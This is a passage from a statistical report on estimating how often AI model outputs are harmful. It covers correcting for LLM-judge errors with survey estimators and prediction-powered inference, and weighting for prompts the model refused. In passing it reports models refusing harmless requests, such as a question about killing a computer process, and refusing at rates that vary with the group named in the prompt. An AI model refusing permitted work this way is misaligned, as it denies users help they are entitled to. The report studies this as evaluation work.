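and differ only in the multiplier λ. So does the Rogan–Gladen correction when the evaluator estimates sensitivity (20/25) and specificity (451/475) from the same subsample. Its multiplier is 1/(Se + Sp − 1), or 1.33.

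| Estimator | λ | Estimate | Standard error (points) | Unbiased? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0 | 5.0% | 0.97 | Exactly |
| Regression, calibration or post-stratification | 0.44 | 4.6% | 0.80 | Approximately |
| Ratio | 0.57 | 4.5% | 0.81 | Approximately |
| Difference | 1 | 4.2% | 1.06 | Exactly |
| Rogan–Gladen | 1.33 | 3.9% | 1.38 | Approximately |

For a fixed λ, the variance is about

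[Var(Y) − 2λ Cov(Y, J) + λ² Var(J)]/n.

In the subsample, Var(Y) is 0.0475, Cov(Y, J) is 0.0356 and Var(J) is 0.0803. The estimator's variance is smallest when the multiplier λ is the regression slope, Cov(Y, J)/Var(J) = 0.44. The ratio estimator does almost as well here because its multiplier is close to 0.44. Any multiplier between 0 and 0.89 gives a lower variance than the human labels alone, and the difference estimator's multiplier of 1 is just above that range.

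### When a judge makes the estimate worse

The difference estimator does worse than the human labels alone because the judge got 29 outputs wrong (24 false alarms and 5 misses), while only 25 outputs were harmful. The estimator's variance comes from the gaps Y − J, which are nonzero only where the judge was wrong, whereas the variance of the human labels comes from the harmful outputs. The estimator removes the variation from the 20 harmful outputs that the judge correctly flagged but adds variation from the 24 false alarms.

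Song and colleagues give the general condition for the difference estimator to have lower variance than human labels alone. When the labelled share is small, Var(J) must be less than 2 Cov(Y, J). If harm is also rare, this means that more than about half of the judge's flags must be correct. In the example, 45% are correct. In the earlier rare-harm example, with 0.1% of outputs harmful and a judge with 90% sensitivity and 99% specificity, only 8% of flags are correct. The difference estimator then has about ten times the variance of the estimate from human labels alone, while the regression estimator reduces that variance by only 7%.

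The error counts from Wan and colleagues show how this would work for real harm judges. The table gives the variance each of four evaluators would produce, as a percentage of the variance from the same number of human labels alone.

| Evaluator | Harmful outputs caught (of 48) | False alarms | Difference estimator | Regression estimator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI moderation | 13 | 45 | 175% | 96% |
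| Phrase matching | 41 | 27 | 73% | 51% |
| HarmBench classifier | 27 | 6 | 58% | 56% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 45 | 20 | 50% | 37% |

OpenAI's classifier had the raw rate closest to the true rate of these four, but it is the least useful auxiliary variable because it mostly flagged the wrong outputs. A simple search for refusal phrases would halve the number of human labels needed. All the prompts were attempts to elicit harm, so these figures may not hold for ordinary traffic.

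### Exact and approximate unbiasedness

The difference p − pₛ averages zero over repeated subsamples, so adding a fixed multiple of it to the estimate adds no bias. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* that the estimate is exactly unbiased for any λ that doesn't depend on the human labels. The regression and ratio estimators use a λ calculated from the same labels they adjust, so λ varies along with p − pₛ and the average of their product is not exactly zero.

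This bias shrinks in proportion to 1/n and the standard error only in proportion to 1/√n, so the bias hardly matters in large samples. For the ratio estimator in the example, the bias is roughly 0.02 points, compared with a standard error of 0.81. An evaluator who wants an exactly unbiased estimate can choose λ from an earlier pilot. Setting λ to 0.3 or 0.6 would give nearly the same precision as 0.44.

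The usual variance formulas for the ratio and regression estimators are also approximate. The textbook chapter *Incorporating auxiliary information to increase sampling precision* gives them only for sufficiently large samples. For the ratio estimator, the subsample needs to include a large number of flagged outputs, because the estimator divides by that number.

Suppose a judge flags only 80 of 10,000 outputs. A random subsample of 500 would contain four flagged outputs on average. If it contains exactly four, and people find three of them harmful along with three unflagged outputs, the ratio estimate is 0.8% × 6/4 = 1.2%. Post-stratification also gives 1.2%. But if the subsample contains only one flagged output, which is harmful, and the same three harmful unflagged ones, the ratio estimate is 0.8% × 4/1 = 3.2%, while post-stratification gives 1.4%. The ratio estimator scales up every harmful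 output, including those the judge missed, even though the shortage of flagged outputs has little bearing on those. The chance of drawing at most one flagged output is about 9%. About 2% of subsamples would contain none, which would leave both the ratio estimator and post-stratification undefined, but the difference estimator would still work.

### Prediction-powered inference

In 2023, Anastasios Angelopoulos and colleagues introduced prediction-powered inference (PPI), a way to combine many machine predictions with a few trusted labels. It quickly became popular in machine learning. Mozer (2026) shows in *PPI is the Difference Estimator* that, for a population average, PPI's formula is identical to the difference estimator, which Cassel, Särndal and Wretman published in 1976. PPI's "rectifier" is the average gap yₛ − pₛ. A later version, PPI++, adds a tuning parameter, which is the regression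 slope. PPI is designed to give valid results whatever the quality of the predictions, which was already the defining property of these survey estimators.

PPI extends the idea to quantities other than averages, such as medians and regression coefficients, and it comes with convenient software. Its assumptions are also somewhat different.

Survey sampling treats the 10,000 outputs as a fixed population, whereas PPI treats them as draws from a wider population. Both give the same estimate, but the difference estimator's standard error is 1.04 points for these 10,000 outputs and 1.06 for the wider population. PPI assumes by default that the labelled and unlabelled outputs are separate draws, which would give 1.10 if the 500 labelled outputs were additional to the 10,000. The choice would matter more with a much smaller set of outputs.

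In the survey version, the labelled outputs also represent the rest, because the evaluator selected them at random from the same set. PPI allows the labelled outputs to come from elsewhere, but then the evaluator has to assume that they are similar to the rest. Mozer points out that if one version of a judge scores the labelled outputs and a later version scores the others, the measured errors may no longer apply. Labellers who skip outputs they find hard to judge cause a similar problem, which also biases an estimate based on the human labels alone.

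Comparing models requires a separate correction for each one. Mozer considers a randomised experiment in which a researcher uses one pooled rectifier for both groups. This adds the same number to each group's average, so it cancels out of the difference and the judge's bias remains, however many labels the researcher collects. In the example from Chouldechova and colleagues, a pooled rectifier would leave the false gap between the two systems at 14 points, whereas a shared Rogan–Gladen correction widens it to 23. Separate rectifiers, each based on a random sample of one system's outputs, would remove the false gap on average.

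Mozer recommends that PPI users borrow two checks from survey practice. One is to compare the judge's errors across the groups of interest. The other is to calculate the design effect, which is the estimator's variance divided by the variance of an estimate from the human labels alone. In the 10,000-output example, the difference estimator's design effect is 1.19, so its variance is 19% higher than with the human labels alone, which is a reason to use regression instead.

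### Comparisons with the Rogan–Gladen correction

Chen and colleagues prove that for yes-or-no labels and a random human-labelled subsample, PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest possible variance in large samples. Plain PPI has the next lowest, and the Rogan–Gladen correction is always worse unless the judge is perfect. This ordering follows from the multipliers. The best λ is a difference between two shares, so it can't exceed 1, while the Rogan–Gladen multiplier is at least 1 for any judge that does better than chance. Plain PPI's multiplier is exactly 1, so it is always at least as close to the best λ as the Rogan–Gladen multiplier is.

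The Rogan–Gladen correction is inefficient here because it uses the human labels to estimate the judge's error rates but does not use the fact that 5% of a random sample was harmful.

In simulations with 2,000 outputs, Chen and colleagues varied the true rate from 10% to 90%, the judge's sensitivity and specificity from 60% to 80%, and the share of outputs labelled by humans from 1% to 10%. PPI++ intervals were typically 35–55% narrower than those from plain PPI. When sensitivity and specificity were both 60%, the Rogan–Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. With only 20 human labels, the Rogan–Gladen estimates were noticeably biased.

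Chen and colleagues then used Chatbot Arena votes on three pairs of models, with 414 to 494 votes per pair, and treated a random 10% of the votes as human labels. The 90% intervals were 27 to 30 points wide for PPI++, 35 to 44 for plain PPI and 76 to 96 for Rogan–Gladen. But the ordinary formula applied to the 41 to 49 human labels alone gives widths of about 24 to 26 points, so the judges seem to have added nothing. In half the cases, the judge's Youden's index was only 0.14. Song and colleagues cite a result for normally distributed data that PPI++ improves on n human labels alone only if the correlation between the predictions and the truth exceeds 1/√(n − 2). For 49 labels, the threshold is 0.15, and a judge with an index of 0.14 has a correlation of about 0.14. Harm labels aren't normally distributed, so the threshold is only a rough guide.

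These comparisons give every method a yes-or-no label, but many judges produce a score. Turning the score into a label discards information and makes the result depend on the cutoff. Wan and colleagues measured a harmful-output rate of 4.6% when they counted scores of 3 or more on a judge's five-point scale as harmful, and 1.3% when they counted only scores of 5. An evaluator who uses the score as an auxiliary variable doesn't need a cutoff. The most efficient approach is to estimate how often people find outputs harmful at each score, use those estimates in place of J, and add the usual correction from the human labels. Chen and colleagues found that a flexible curve gives narrower intervals than a straight line when the relationship between scores and harm is curved.

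Landesberg and Narayan (2025), in *Causal Judge Evaluation*, compared a score-based method with the Rogan–Gladen correction on 9,999 pairs of Chatbot Arena responses, using the same judge and the same number of trusted labels for both. The judge's average Youden's index was about 0.41. Both methods' 95% intervals contained the true value at least 95% of the time, but the typical error was 0.4 points for the score-based method and 6.1 points for Rogan–Gladen, even with the best cutoff. Landesberg and Narayan attribute the gap to two features of Rogan–Gladen: it loses score information by applying a cutoff, and it divides by Youden's index.

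### When the labelled outputs are not a random sample

The Rogan–Gladen correction is the better choice when the labelled set has a different share of harmful outputs from the test set and the evaluator can't correct for how the labelled outputs were selected. Suppose the evaluator in the 10,000-output example has no random subsample and uses 500 labelled outputs from an earlier project, half of them harmful. Suppose also that the judge has the same sensitivity and specificity on both sets.

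| Estimator | Random subsample | Earlier set, half harmful |
|---|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 5.0% | 50.0% |
| Regression | 4.6% | 23.5% |
| Ratio | 4.5% | 9.4% |
| Difference | 4.2% | 15.5% |
| Rogan–Gladen | 3.9% | 3.9% |

Only the Rogan–Gladen estimate stays the same, because it does not use the harmful share of the labelled set. Landesberg and Narayan found the same pattern when they varied the share of one outcome in the labelled set from 30% to 70% while its share in the test set stayed at about 51%. The average bias of the Rogan–Gladen correction was less than 0.7 points, whereas the bias of their own method ranged from −14 to +14 points.

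The advantage disappears if the judge's error rates differ between the two sets. If the evaluator picked the labelled outputs from the test set with known unequal probabilities, weighting each one by 1/πᵢ, where πᵢ is its probability of being picked, makes the difference estimator unbiased again.

Landesberg and Narayan also propose a test for evaluators who want to use labels of one model's outputs to calibrate scores for another model. The evaluator labels 50 to 200 of the new model's outputs and checks whether the average gap between those labels and the calibrated scores is zero. In their main benchmark, where GPT-5 supplied the trusted labels, three models passed. A fourth, set up to give deliberately unhelpful answers, failed because the method overrated it by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1.

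A gap that large is easy to detect, but a smaller gap that still matters for a rare harm may not be. With a judge like the one in the 10,000-output example, 200 labels would measure the average gap with a standard error of about 1.3 points. A bias of 2 points would usually go undetected, even though it is large relative to a harmful-output rate of about 5%. It is safer to add the measured gap to the estimate whether or not it is statistically significant, as the difference estimator does.

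### How many human labels to collect

Jane Paik Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, uses these estimators to plan an evaluation. The judge first scores all N outputs, and then people label a random subsample, selected with probabilities that the evaluator sets. Kim analyses the results with a "doubly robust" estimator, which is valid if either the prediction model or the labelling probabilities are correct. Because the evaluator sets the probabilities, they are correct by design. For an average, the estimator is the general difference estimator from the proof above, with the judge's label or a better prediction in place of J.

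Let n* be the number of human labels that would give the desired precision without a judge, and let R² be the squared correlation between the human labels and the predictions. If every output has the same chance of human labelling, Kim's variance formula implies that the evaluator needs

n = N(1 − R²)/(N/n* − R²)

human labels. As N grows, n falls towards a floor of n*(1 − R²). With n* = 200 and R² = 0.7, for example, the evaluator needs 92 human labels if the judge scores 400 outputs and 65 if it scores 2,000. However many outputs the judge scores, the number never falls below 60.

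In the 10,000-output example, R² is 0.33. With judge scores, about 340 human labels give the same precision as 500 without them, and scoring more outputs could reduce the 340 only to 334. In the rare-harm example, R² is 0.07, so judge scores save almost no human labeling.

The evaluator has to estimate R² from a pilot. Kim warns that overestimating R² leads to too few human labels, and suggests planning with a deliberately low value. The estimated harmful-output rate stays unbiased even if R² is overestimated, but it will be less precise than planned.

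Labelling a larger share of some groups of outputs than others can further reduce the number of human labels needed. Kim describes an evaluation with two groups of 500 outputs, in which judge scores predict human labels well in one group (R² = 0.8) and poorly in the other (R² = 0.3). Matching the precision of 200 human labels alone takes at least 94 labels, 33 from the first group and 61 from the second. Labelling both groups at the same rate would take about 101. Across the cases Kim tried, using different rates reduced the number of labels by at most 12.9% compared with a single rate.

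For harm, the most useful groups are often the flagged and unflagged outputs, because uncertainty about harm differs much more between them. In the 10,000-output example, 45% of flagged outputs are harmful, compared with 1% of the others. A rule that Jerzy Neyman published in 1934, which Mozer recommends to PPI users, sets each group's share of the labels in proportion to its size times the standard deviation of its values. Under this rule, the evaluator would label 147 flagged outputs and 353 unflagged ones. This reduces the standard error from 0.80 to about 0.61 percentage points, and about 290 labels would be enough to match the original 0.80. The evaluator must calculate the harmful share separately in each group and weight it by the group's size, because flagged outputs are heavily overrepresented in the labelled set.

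The reduction in variance is even larger in the rare-harm example. With 500 human labels divided by the same rule, 116 for flagged outputs and 384 for unflagged ones, the variance is about a sixth of that with 500 randomly chosen labels. But only about one in 10,000 unflagged outputs is harmful, so roughly 96% of such evaluations would find no harmful output among the 384. Their estimates would average 0.09%, just below the true rate of 0.1%, and their standard errors would include no uncertainty about harmful outputs the judge missed. In most of the remaining 4%, a single harmful output among the 384 would add 0.26 percentage points to the estimate.

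## Weighting for missing outputs with an error-prone risk score

Follow-up runs often can't recover the answers a model refuses to give, so an evaluator may have to use the answers it did give to estimate how harmful the missing ones would have been. Survey statisticians do this by giving extra weight to respondents who resemble the non-respondents, which requires some information about both groups. The evaluator needs a score computed from the prompt alone, such as a classifier's rating of how dangerous the request is, because a refused prompt leaves the judge no answer to score.

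### Propensity weights and calibration weights

Let H be 1 if an answer to a prompt would be harmful, R be 1 if the model answered, and X be what the evaluator knows about every prompt. The response propensity is p(x) = P(R = 1 | X = x), the chance that the model answers a prompt of type x. The weighted estimate for n prompts is

θ̂ = (1/n) Σ Hᵢ/p(xᵢ),

where the sum runs over the answered prompts. If the model answers 40% of prompts of some type, each answer counts 2.5 times, once for itself and 1.5 times for refused prompts of that type.

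This is Horvitz–Thompson weighting, except that no sampling plan fixed the propensities, so the evaluator has to estimate them. Dagdoug and Haziza explain that statistical agencies often fit a logistic regression, group units with similar estimated propensities, and use each group's actual response rate in place of the individual estimates. Grouping limits the effect of a few very small estimates, which would otherwise produce very large weights.

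Calibration does not require explicit propensities. It weights the answered prompts to match known totals for all the prompts, such as the number rated high-risk. Earlier, it removed chance imbalances from a random human-labelled subsample, but here it has to correct for which prompts the model answered. *Using Calibration Weighting to Adjust for Nonresponse Under a Plausible Model*, by Chang and Kott, describes the theory behind this use, which treats response as an additional phase of random sampling. If X only sorts prompts into groups, calibration and propensity weighting give the same weights.

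Both normally need the missing answers to be missing at random within each group of prompts. Little and Vartivarian (2005), in *Does Weighting for Nonresponse Increase the Variance of Survey Means?*, give the bias when this fails:

bias = Σ (group's share of all prompts) × (harmful share among its answered prompts − harmful share among all its prompts).

They also show that weighting removes much bias only if the grouping variable predicts both response and outcome. Weighting by a score that predicts refusals but not harm adds variance and leaves the bias unchanged. In some cases, weighting increases the bias.

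### A risk score that is right 80% of the time

Suppose an evaluator sends 10,000 prompts, half high-risk and half low-risk. The model answers 40% of the high-risk prompts, and 20% of those answers are harmful. It answers 90% of the low-risk prompts, and 2% of those answers are harmful. Within each risk level, refusal is independent of whether the answer would be harmful. If the model had answered every prompt, 11% of its answers would have been harmful.

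The evaluator has a risk score that puts 80% of prompts at each level in the right group.

| Group | Prompts | Answered | Harmful answers | Harmful share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Truly high-risk | 5,000 | 2,000 | 400 | 20.0% |
| Truly low-risk | 5,000 | 4,500 | 90 | 2.0% |
| Scored high-risk | 5,000 | 2,500 | 338 | 13.5% |
| Scored low-risk | 5,000 | 4,000 | 152 | 3.8% |

The answered prompts alone give 490/6,500, or 7.5%. Weighting by true risk gives 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11%. Weighting by the score gives 0.5 × 13.5% + 0.5 × 3.8% = 8.7%, which removes only about a third of the bias.

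The reason is that outputs are missing at random given the true risk, but not given the score. The group scored low-risk contains 1,000 prompts that are really high-risk and 4,000 that are really low-risk. The model refuses 600 of the high-risk prompts and 400 of the low-risk ones, so 60% of the refused prompts in this group are high-risk, compared with 10% of the answered ones. Had the model answered the refused prompts, 12.8% of those answers would have been harmful, compared with 3.8% of the answers it gave.

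Weighting with a more accurate risk score removes more of the bias from missing outputs, but the share removed is smaller than the score's accuracy. A score that is right 90% of the time removes 60% of the bias, and one that is right 95% of the time removes 78%.

Current prompt classifiers make errors. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) reports an average F1 of 92.1 across seven benchmarks for its larger model, and 84.5 on the hardest. (F1 combines the share of flags that are right with the share of harmful prompts caught.) *GLiGuard* (2026) reports an average F1 of 87.7 across five benchmarks. These figures measure how well the classifiers recognise harmful prompts. Predicting whether a particular model's answer would be harmful is a different task and probably a harder one, because it also depends on the model's knowledge.

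### West and Little's pattern-mixture remedy

*Nonresponse Adjustment of Survey Estimates Based on Auxiliary Variables Subject to Error* (West and Little, 2013) studies this problem in household surveys. A survey agency can buy commercial data about every sampled household, but the data contain errors, and only the households that respond reveal their true values. If response depends on the true values, weighting by the commercial data leaves a bias.

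Their remedy uses a pattern-mixture model, which describes respondents and non-respondents separately and then combines them. Its main assumption is that, given the true value, response is unrelated to both the error-prone proxy and the outcome. The relationship between the proxy and the true value is then the same in both groups, so the statistician can estimate it from respondents, who have both values, and use it to infer non-respondents' true values from their proxies.

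In the example, the proxy is the risk score. Code high risk as 1 and low risk as 0, and suppose that people have labelled the true risk of the answered prompts. Let β be the slope from a regression of the score on true risk among these prompts. Then

mean true risk of refused prompts = mean true risk of answered prompts + (mean score of refused − mean score of answered)/β.

Of the answered prompts, 30.8% are high-risk and 38.5% are scored high-risk. Of the refused prompts, 71.4% are scored high-risk. The slope is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the share of refused prompts that are high-risk is 0.308 + (0.714 − 0.385)/0.6 = 85.7%. Answers to high-risk prompts are harmful 18 percentage points more often than answers to low-risk ones, so the refused prompts would have produced harmful answers 7.5% + 0.18 × (85.7% − 30.8%) = 17.4% of the time. The overall rate is therefore 0.65 × 7.5% + 0.35 × 17.4% = 11%,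 which is the correct rate.

The slope of 0.6 is also the score's Youden's index. As with the Rogan–Gladen correction, dividing by a small index makes the estimate unstable. West and Little warn against using their method with a weak proxy. They derive the method for normally distributed variables and leave yes-or-no variables to later work, but the formulas for averages hold in this two-level example.

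West and Little tested the method on simulated samples of 1,000 units, with 1,000 repetitions per setting. The table gives the bias in the estimated mean of the true variable, as a percentage of that mean.

| Correlation between proxy and true value | Non-response | No adjustment | Weighting by the proxy | Pattern-mixture |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 25% | −20.0% | −3.8% | 0.0% |
| 0.9 | 75% | −42.8% | −8.4% | 0.0% |
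| 0.6 | 25% | −20.0% | −12.7% | 0.2% |
| 0.6 | 75% | −42.8% | −27.5% | 0.0% |

With a correlation of 0.6 and 25% non-response, only about 1% of the 95% intervals from weighting contained the true value, compared with 96% of the pattern-mixture intervals. These simulations drew data from the model that the pattern-mixture method assumes. In a second set, response followed a logistic curve in the true value, and the method's bias stayed within about 0.25%. When response was completely random, the method wasn't needed, and at a correlation of 0.6 its typical error was about a third larger than that of ordinary weighting.

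The method's results on real data were much less conclusive. A German survey sampled 48,250 households, and 11,969 responded. West and Little used the average purchasing power of a household's city block as a proxy for its income, but the proxy's correlation with reported income was only 0.22. The responding households' average monthly income was 1,815 euros, and the pattern-mixture estimate was 1,797. Adding the survey's sampling weights as another variable raised the estimate by 438 euros to 2,235, with an interval from 1,933 to 2,585. Ordinary weighting with the same information gave 1,860. West and Little think the lower figures are biased, but they had no true income figure to check against.

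### Kott's calibration remedy

Phillip Kott, a survey statistician at RTI International, solves the same problem with weights in *Calibration Weighting for Nonresponse with a Flawed but Survey-Corrected Frame Variable* (2015). His method lets the weights depend on the true values, which are known only for respondents, while requiring the weighted totals to match on the error-prone values, which are known for everyone.

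In the example, let a be the weight for answered high-risk prompts and b the weight for answered low-risk ones. The score put 1,600 of the answered high-risk prompts and 900 of the low-risk ones in its high-risk group, and 400 and 3,600 in its low-risk group. Each group must add up to 5,000:

1,600a + 900b = 5,000
400a + 3,600b = 5,000.

The solution is a = 2.5 and b = 1.11, the inverses of the 40% and 90% answer rates. The evaluator can then calculate the estimate, (400 × 2.5 + 90 × 1.11)/10,000, or 11%, without knowing the true risk of any refused prompt.

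Kott's example has 1,000 units, half with a true value of 1. Units with a value of 1 respond 60% of the time, and the others 90%. The frame correctly marks 300 of the 500 units with a value of 1 and misses the other 200. In one simulated sample, weighting by the frame's values gave a mean of 0.445, while Kott's method gave 0.506, close to the true mean of 0.5. Kott's method also had a higher standard error, 0.022 compared with 0.017.

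Kott also tried correcting the frame's values for respondents, keeping the flawed values for everyone else, and weighting by the mixture. That gave 0.420, the worst of the three. An evaluator would make the same mistake by correcting the risk scores of answered prompts after reading them but leaving the refused prompts' scores unchanged.

A later paper, *Calibration Weighting for Nonresponse with Proxy Frame Variables* (Kott, 2016), applied the method to a US household energy survey, using neighbourhood figures as proxies for each household's income and home ownership. The estimated share of owner-occupied homes was 71% with no adjustment, 68% with proxy weighting and about 64% with the new method. The estimated share of households with incomes below $60,000 was 54%, 55% and 62%, respectively. Kott takes this as evidence that proxy weighting corrects only part of the bias. The standard error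 for income nearly doubled, and the true figures were again unknown.

### When refusals and risk scores share their errors

Both remedies assume that the score's errors are independent of refusal, given the true risk. This is plausible for a neighbourhood average, which a household probably never considers when deciding whether to return a questionnaire. It is much less plausible for a risk score, because the classifier and the model receive the same prompt and may respond to the same words. For example, the word "killing" in a question about killing a computer process may cause the classifier to flag the question wrongly and the model to refuse it.

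Suppose the overall answer rates stay at 40% and 90% but now depend on the wording too. The model answers 30% of high-risk prompts that the score catches and 80% of those it misses. It answers 60% of low-risk prompts that the score wrongly flags and 97.5% of the rest. Harm still depends only on true risk, so the target is still 11%. Kott's equations become

1,200a + 600b = 5,000
800a + 3,900b = 5,000,

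which gives a = 3.93, b = 0.48 and an estimate of 16.1%. West and Little's formulas give the same figure. Ordinary weighting by the score gives 9.5%, and the unadjusted rate is 7.5%, so in this case the remedies do worse than making no correction.

The weight of 0.48 is a warning sign, since every answered prompt should count at least once. But smaller violations may not push a weight below 1. For example, if wording affected only the high-risk prompts, and the model answered 37.5% of those the score catches and 50% of those it misses, the estimate would be 11.8% and both weights would be above 1.

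Statisticians call this error "bias amplification". In *A cautionary tale on instrumental calibration*, Lesage, Haziza and D'Haultfœuille (2018) simulated a population in which about half the units responded and the unadjusted estimate was 9.0% too low. When the proxy had a correlation of 0.4 with the variable that drove response, and 0.5 with a hidden variable that also affected response, calibration like Kott's gave an estimate 12.0% too low. With a weaker proxy, which had a correlation of 0.2 with the driving variable, the estimate was 23.5% too low. Even when it was unrelated to the hidden variable, the weaker proxy raised the standard error from 2.4% for the unadjusted estimate to 8.6%.

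An evaluator can read refused prompts, an advantage that Kott, West and Little did not have, because a survey does not learn the income of a household that never replies. People can label the true risk of a random sample of both refused and answered prompts, and the evaluator can weight by those labels instead of the score. In the example, this gives 11% even when the score and the refusals share their errors, because the weights no longer depend on the score.

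However, the labels must capture everything in the prompt that affects both refusal and harm. Suppose the high-risk prompts are of two equally common kinds. The model answers 20% of the first kind, with 30% of answers harmful, and 60% of the second, with 10% harmful. The average answer rate is still 40% and the average harm rate across the two kinds is still 20%, but now only 15% of the high-risk answers the model gives are harmful. Even perfect labels of high and low risk would give an estimate of 0.5 × 15% + 0.5 × 2% = 8.5%.

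Refusals can depend on more than risk. *Characterizing Selective Refusal Bias in Large Language Models* (2025) found that models refused harmful requests at rates that varied with the group named in the prompt, with some of the highest rates for Jews and Muslims. If the harmfulness of the answers also varies by group, weighting by risk alone leaves a bias.

### Why features that predict harm are poor proxies

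An evaluator who doesn't trust any set of risk labels might assume that refusal depends directly on whether the answer would be harmful. Harm is then the true value, known only for answered prompts, and the risk score is still the proxy. Statisticians call a proxy used this way a shadow variable. It must predict the outcome but be independent of response given the outcome and any other variables in the response model.

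In the original example, the score put 338 harmful and 2,162 harmless answers in its high-risk group, and 152 and 3,848 in its low-risk group. With a now the weight for harmful answers and b the weight for harmless ones, the equations are

338a + 2,162b = 5,000
152a + 3,848b = 5,000.

They give a = 8.67, b = 0.96 and a harmful-output rate of 42.5%, nearly four times the true rate. A perfect risk score would give the same 42.5%. The model refuses high-risk prompts more often even when the answer would be harmless, but the method has to attribute the whole difference in refusals to harm. The method would be right only if, among prompts whose answers would be harmless, the model refused risky-looking ones as often as the rest.

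Bücker (2026), in *The price of a weak shadow variable*, proves that this conflict is unavoidable when a selector scores each case to predict the outcome as well as it can within some class of formulas, and a higher score always raises the chance of selection. Any feature that improves the prediction within that class changes the score. It therefore also changes the chance of selection, so it can't be a shadow variable.

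Bücker's examples come from lending, where a bank sees repayment only for the applicants it accepts. A German bank accepted 4,000 of 9,780 applicants using 13 characteristics. An earlier analysis that Bücker co-wrote had used months at the current address as the shadow variable because it hardly affected acceptance, but it was also a poor predictor of default. The only strong predictor, the credit bureau score, also affected acceptance. As a result, the data could barely determine how selective the bank had been. The odds of accepting a good applicant could have been anywhere from 1.6 to about 630,000 times the odds of accepting a bad one. In a second set of 1.8 million loan applications, all six characteristics affected acceptance.

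A model trained to refuse dangerous requests is a similar but less exact selector, since it also refuses many harmless requests. That inexactness doesn't make the risk score usable. In Bücker's simulations, a feature became usable only when its entire effect on the outcome took a form that the selector couldn't use. Reducing the part that the selector could use made almost no difference until none was left.

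A usable shadow variable for refusals would therefore have to predict harm through something that played no part in refusal training. One candidate is the model's knowledge of the subject, measured with harmless questions from the same field. This variable would satisfy the condition if the model refused every request for a toxin recipe, whether or not it could give a correct one. The data can't confirm this, so the evaluator would have to argue for it from knowledge of how the developer trained the model.

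### Weighting by the whole prompt

The evaluator can instead replace the single risk score with much more information about the prompt. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, estimates refusal propensities from a moderation score and 1,024 numbers that represent the prompt's meaning. Kireyev uses logs from 15 chatbots to study whether users keep chatting after a refusal. This outcome is different from harmfulness, but the weighting needs a similar assumption. In these logs, the same model sometimes refused one prompt and answered a near-identical one. Kireyev treats that variation as chance because the models pick their words partly at random.

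If refusal depends only on the prompt and on chance, answers are missing at random given the full prompt. *Counterfactually Comparing Abstaining Classifiers* (2023) makes the same argument for classifiers that can decline to predict. The argument is weaker for a model that drafts an answer in its reasoning and then refuses based on that draft, because refusal then depends on the missing answer. Kireyev also acknowledges that the 1,024 numbers may miss something that affects refusals, such as a sign of a jailbreak.

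Weighting also requires every kind of prompt to have a reasonable chance of an answer. Kireyev had to exclude six of 19 model-and-dataset combinations from the main results, including one in which Llama 2 refused 68% of the risky prompts, leaving too few answers for comparison. If a model answers 1% of some kind of prompt, each answer gets a weight of 100. With 100 such prompts in a test of 1,000, the evaluator would expect one answer, and the estimate would be 10 percentage points higher if that answer were harmful than if it were harmless. About 37% of such tests would produce no answers to these prompts, so weighting could not account for them.

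## Missing outputs and judge errors at the same time

The corrections for missing outputs assume that every label is right, and the corrections for wrong labels assume that no outputs are missing. Tests of AI agents often break both assumptions.

Suppose an evaluator runs an agent on long tasks, and a time limit that exists only in the test cuts off 30% of the runs. Of the completed runs, 2% are harmful, and 10% of the cut-off runs would have been harmful if they had finished. The judge has 85% sensitivity and 97% specificity on both kinds of run. The true harmful-output rate is 0.7 × 2% + 0.3 × 10% = 4.4%.

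The judge flags 0.02 × 85% + 0.98 × 3% = 4.64% of the completed runs. If the evaluator resumed the cut-off runs and let them finish, the judge would flag 0.10 × 85% + 0.90 × 3% = 11.2% of them.

| What the evaluator corrects | Calculation | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Judge's rate on completed runs | 4.6% |
| Judge errors only | (0.0464 + 0.97 − 1)/0.82 | 2.0% |
| Missing runs only | 0.7 × 4.64% + 0.3 × 11.2% | 6.6% |
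| Both | 0.7 × 2.0% + 0.3 × 10.0% | 4.4% |

### Why one correction can make the estimate worse

The uncorrected rate is almost right because two large errors nearly cancel. The judge's errors raise the rate by 2.64 percentage points (2.94 from false alarms, minus 0.30 from misses), and the missing runs lower it by 0.3 × (10% − 2%) = 2.40 points. Correcting only one of these errors makes the estimate less accurate because the other remains.

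The two errors push the estimate in opposite directions when the judge overstates harm and the missing outputs are more harmful than the rest. Both conditions are likely for rare harms. A judge overstates any rate below its break-even rate, which is 16.7% here, and time limits and provider filters can both remove harmful outputs more often than harmless ones. In the report's opening example, however, both errors lowered the estimate. Correcting only the judge errors would have raised it from 6.0% to 6.7%, and correcting only for the missing outputs would have raised it to about 7.9%, both closer to the true 9.0%.

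When the errors cancel, fixing only one of them can make the estimated rate less accurate. If the evaluator switched to a judge with 99.5% specificity, the uncorrected rate would fall from 4.6% to 2.2%. If the evaluator instead kept the old judge and removed the time limit, the rate would rise from 4.6% to 6.6%, and a reader comparing those two figures might conclude that the agent had become more dangerous.

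### The joint estimator

To correct for both missing outputs and judge errors, the evaluator can combine the 1946 follow-up method with the difference estimator. Of n runs, n₁ finish and n₂ are cut off. The evaluator picks r of the n₂ cut-off runs at random and resumes them from their saved state until they finish. The judge labels all n₁ finished runs and all r resumed runs, and people label a random subsample of each group.

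Let w₁ = n₁/n and w₂ = n₂/n. Let p₁ be the share of completed runs that the judge flags, and let d₁ be the average of the human label minus the judge's label in the human-labelled subsample of those runs. Let p₂ and d₂ be the same quantities for the followed-up runs. The estimate is

θ̂ = w₁(p₁ + d₁) + w₂(p₂ + d₂).

If the subsamples reflect their groups exactly, the example gives 0.7 × (4.64% − 2.64%) + 0.3 × (11.2% − 1.2%) = 4.4%.

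To prove that this is unbiased, we average over the random choices in reverse order. We first hold the n runs and the r follow-ups fixed, so only the choice of runs for human labelling is random. The judge's labels then cancel, as in the proof for the difference estimator, so p₂ + d₂ averages to the harmful share of the followed-up runs and p₁ + d₁ averages to ȳ₁, the harmful share of the completed runs.

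The second and last steps follow the 1946 proof. When we also average over the possible choices of follow-ups, their harmful share becomes ȳ₂, the share for all n₂ cut-off runs, and the estimate becomes w₁ȳ₁ + w₂ȳ₂, the harmful share of the whole sample. Averaging this over the possible samples gives the rate for the frame, so E(θ̂) = θ.

| Condition | Where the proof uses it | How an evaluator could break it |
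|---|---|---|
| The runs are a random sample from the frame | Last step | Choosing tasks by hand |
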